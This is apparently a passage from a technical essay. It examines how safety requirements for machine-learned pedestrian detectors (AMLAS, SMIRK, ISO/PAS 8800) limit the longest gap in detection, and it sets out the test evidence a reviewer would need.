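The University of York's AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of learned components, gives example requirements for developers to adapt. The original guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), includes the requirement that a model identify people with at least 93% accuracy. Like any accuracy threshold, this does not limit the longest gap in detection.

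In two other AMLAS examples, the rest of the system handles the model's brief misses. In one, the system ignores the disappearance of a known pedestrian for "a small number of frames". In the other, the model is only 80% accurate, and the system uses the majority result over several frames. Neither example gives the number of frames. The first approach also doesn't help with a pedestrian the system has not yet identified. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim holds only for a particular system and environment. A developer would therefore have to derive the missing numbers from a time budget.

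Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, specify that their detector should miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The longest possible gap is one frame if this limit applies to every five consecutive frames. But if it applies to the average over a ten-second recording at their 30 frames a second, the detector could miss a pedestrian for two consecutive seconds.

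Their requirement applies from 50 metres before the crossing, which they give as the distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. But a car that loses 20 km/h per second, as they assume, stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is the distance it would cover in three seconds without slowing down. The extra 25 metres add a safety margin and leave 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, for detection.

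SMIRK's developers adapted the rule to 10 frames a second, which makes a single missed frame last three times as long. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, their detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of the five frames. Where the rule holds, a tracker that needs three consecutive detections would confirm the pedestrian by frame 6 at the latest, two frames before the budget in the first example runs out. The rule also excludes the scattered pattern in that example, because the misses at frames 3 and 6 fall within one five-frame sequence.

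The requirement sets no limit on misses in the other 1% of sequences. If each pedestrian appears for the same length of time, a detector that never finds one pedestrian in 100 but finds the other 99 in every frame would pass. It would also meet SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed detections within 50 metres. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with a miss rate of 7% would break the five-frame rule in about 4% of sequences and fail. A detector that never finds some pedestrians can therefore meet the numerical requirements, while one with brief, random misses that a tracker could fill can fail them.

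SMIRK's documents also set a requirement for false detections on single images, allowing the detector one false positive per 1,000 images. The system is designed to check each image when its radar reports an object on a collision course, and the published process does not require several images to agree before the system brakes. If errors were independent, 40 images of a traffic cone during a four-second approach would give about a 4% chance of at least one false pedestrian detection.

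International standards leave such limits to the developer. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a missed pedestrian. SMIRK's developers followed its cycle of analysing hazards, testing the system and modifying it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to Jama Software (2025), a supplier of requirements software, its clause on safety requirements has three objectives, none of which sets a maximum number of missed frames: to specify a complete and consistent set of requirements, to refine them with what developers learn from testing, and to specify the system's limitations across its possible inputs.

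Jama Software's slides suggest, as an example, that a network should not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row in "108 hours", probably a misprint for 10⁸. This requirement would limit each gap in detection to one frame, but no developer could test it directly, because 10⁸ hours is more than 11,000 years. If a pedestrian were always nearby, the network processed 10 frames a second and misses were independent, it could miss the pedestrian only about once in 1.9 million frames to meet the requirement. The rate would have to be even lower if a miss in one frame made a miss in the next more likely.

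| Source | Example requirement | Longest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 93% | no limit |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | No object missed in more than 1 in 5 frames | one frame, if the rule applies to every five consecutive frames |
| *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* | At most one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences | one frame in 99% of sequences, no limit in the rest |
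| Jama Software | No two consecutive misses in 10⁸ hours | one frame, except in extremely rare cases |

A requirement based on the time budget would count encounters with pedestrians instead of frames. For example, the tracker might have to confirm a pedestrian within eight frames of her becoming visible at 90 metres, in all but one in 10,000 encounters under each defined condition. A second limit would cover gaps in tracking after confirmation.

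### Evidence for a reviewer

To check such a requirement, a reviewer needs results from unbroken sequences, separated by condition. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, and every condition with its own limit needs as many. Few developers could record that many pedestrians in fog, so the safety argument will usually also rely on simulation, a second sensor or a rule that the car must not drive itself in fog.

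The sequences also have to resemble real driving. SMIRK's developers generated their image data with the simulated car standing still, so the background did not move between frames as it would from a moving car. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly. Either flaw could make a detector look steadier than it would be in traffic.

For each sequence, the reviewer should see both the detector's unfiltered output and the tracker's output, because an unbroken track can hide long runs of missed detections. The results should include both false objects and misses, since changing the threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

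Repeated runs show whether the result of a test depends on chance. A tester can replay the same recording several times on the vehicle's computer and count how often the software confirms a track in a different frame. If the software is deterministic, the tester has to vary the pedestrian's starting position or the image noise slightly instead.

A change to the model, threshold, filter or hardware can invalidate earlier results. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage of AMLAS, including tests of the integrated system, for every update. Under the method in *The missing link*, a developer who retrains the detector must measure new miss rates but can keep the scenarios and test sets. A new filter setting changes which pattern of misses is dangerous. If the tracker in the stopped-car example dropped a vehicle after five misses instead of nine, ten misses could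 cause a crash. With the same detector, the limit on the chance of that pattern in ordinary scenes would rise almost 300-fold, from 0.00115% to about 0.33%.

New hardware can have a similar effect by changing the frame rate. If a cheaper processor handled 8 frames a second instead of 10, the time budget for the car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover six frames instead of eight. The car could then tolerate only three initial misses instead of five, even if the model's output for each image stayed the same.
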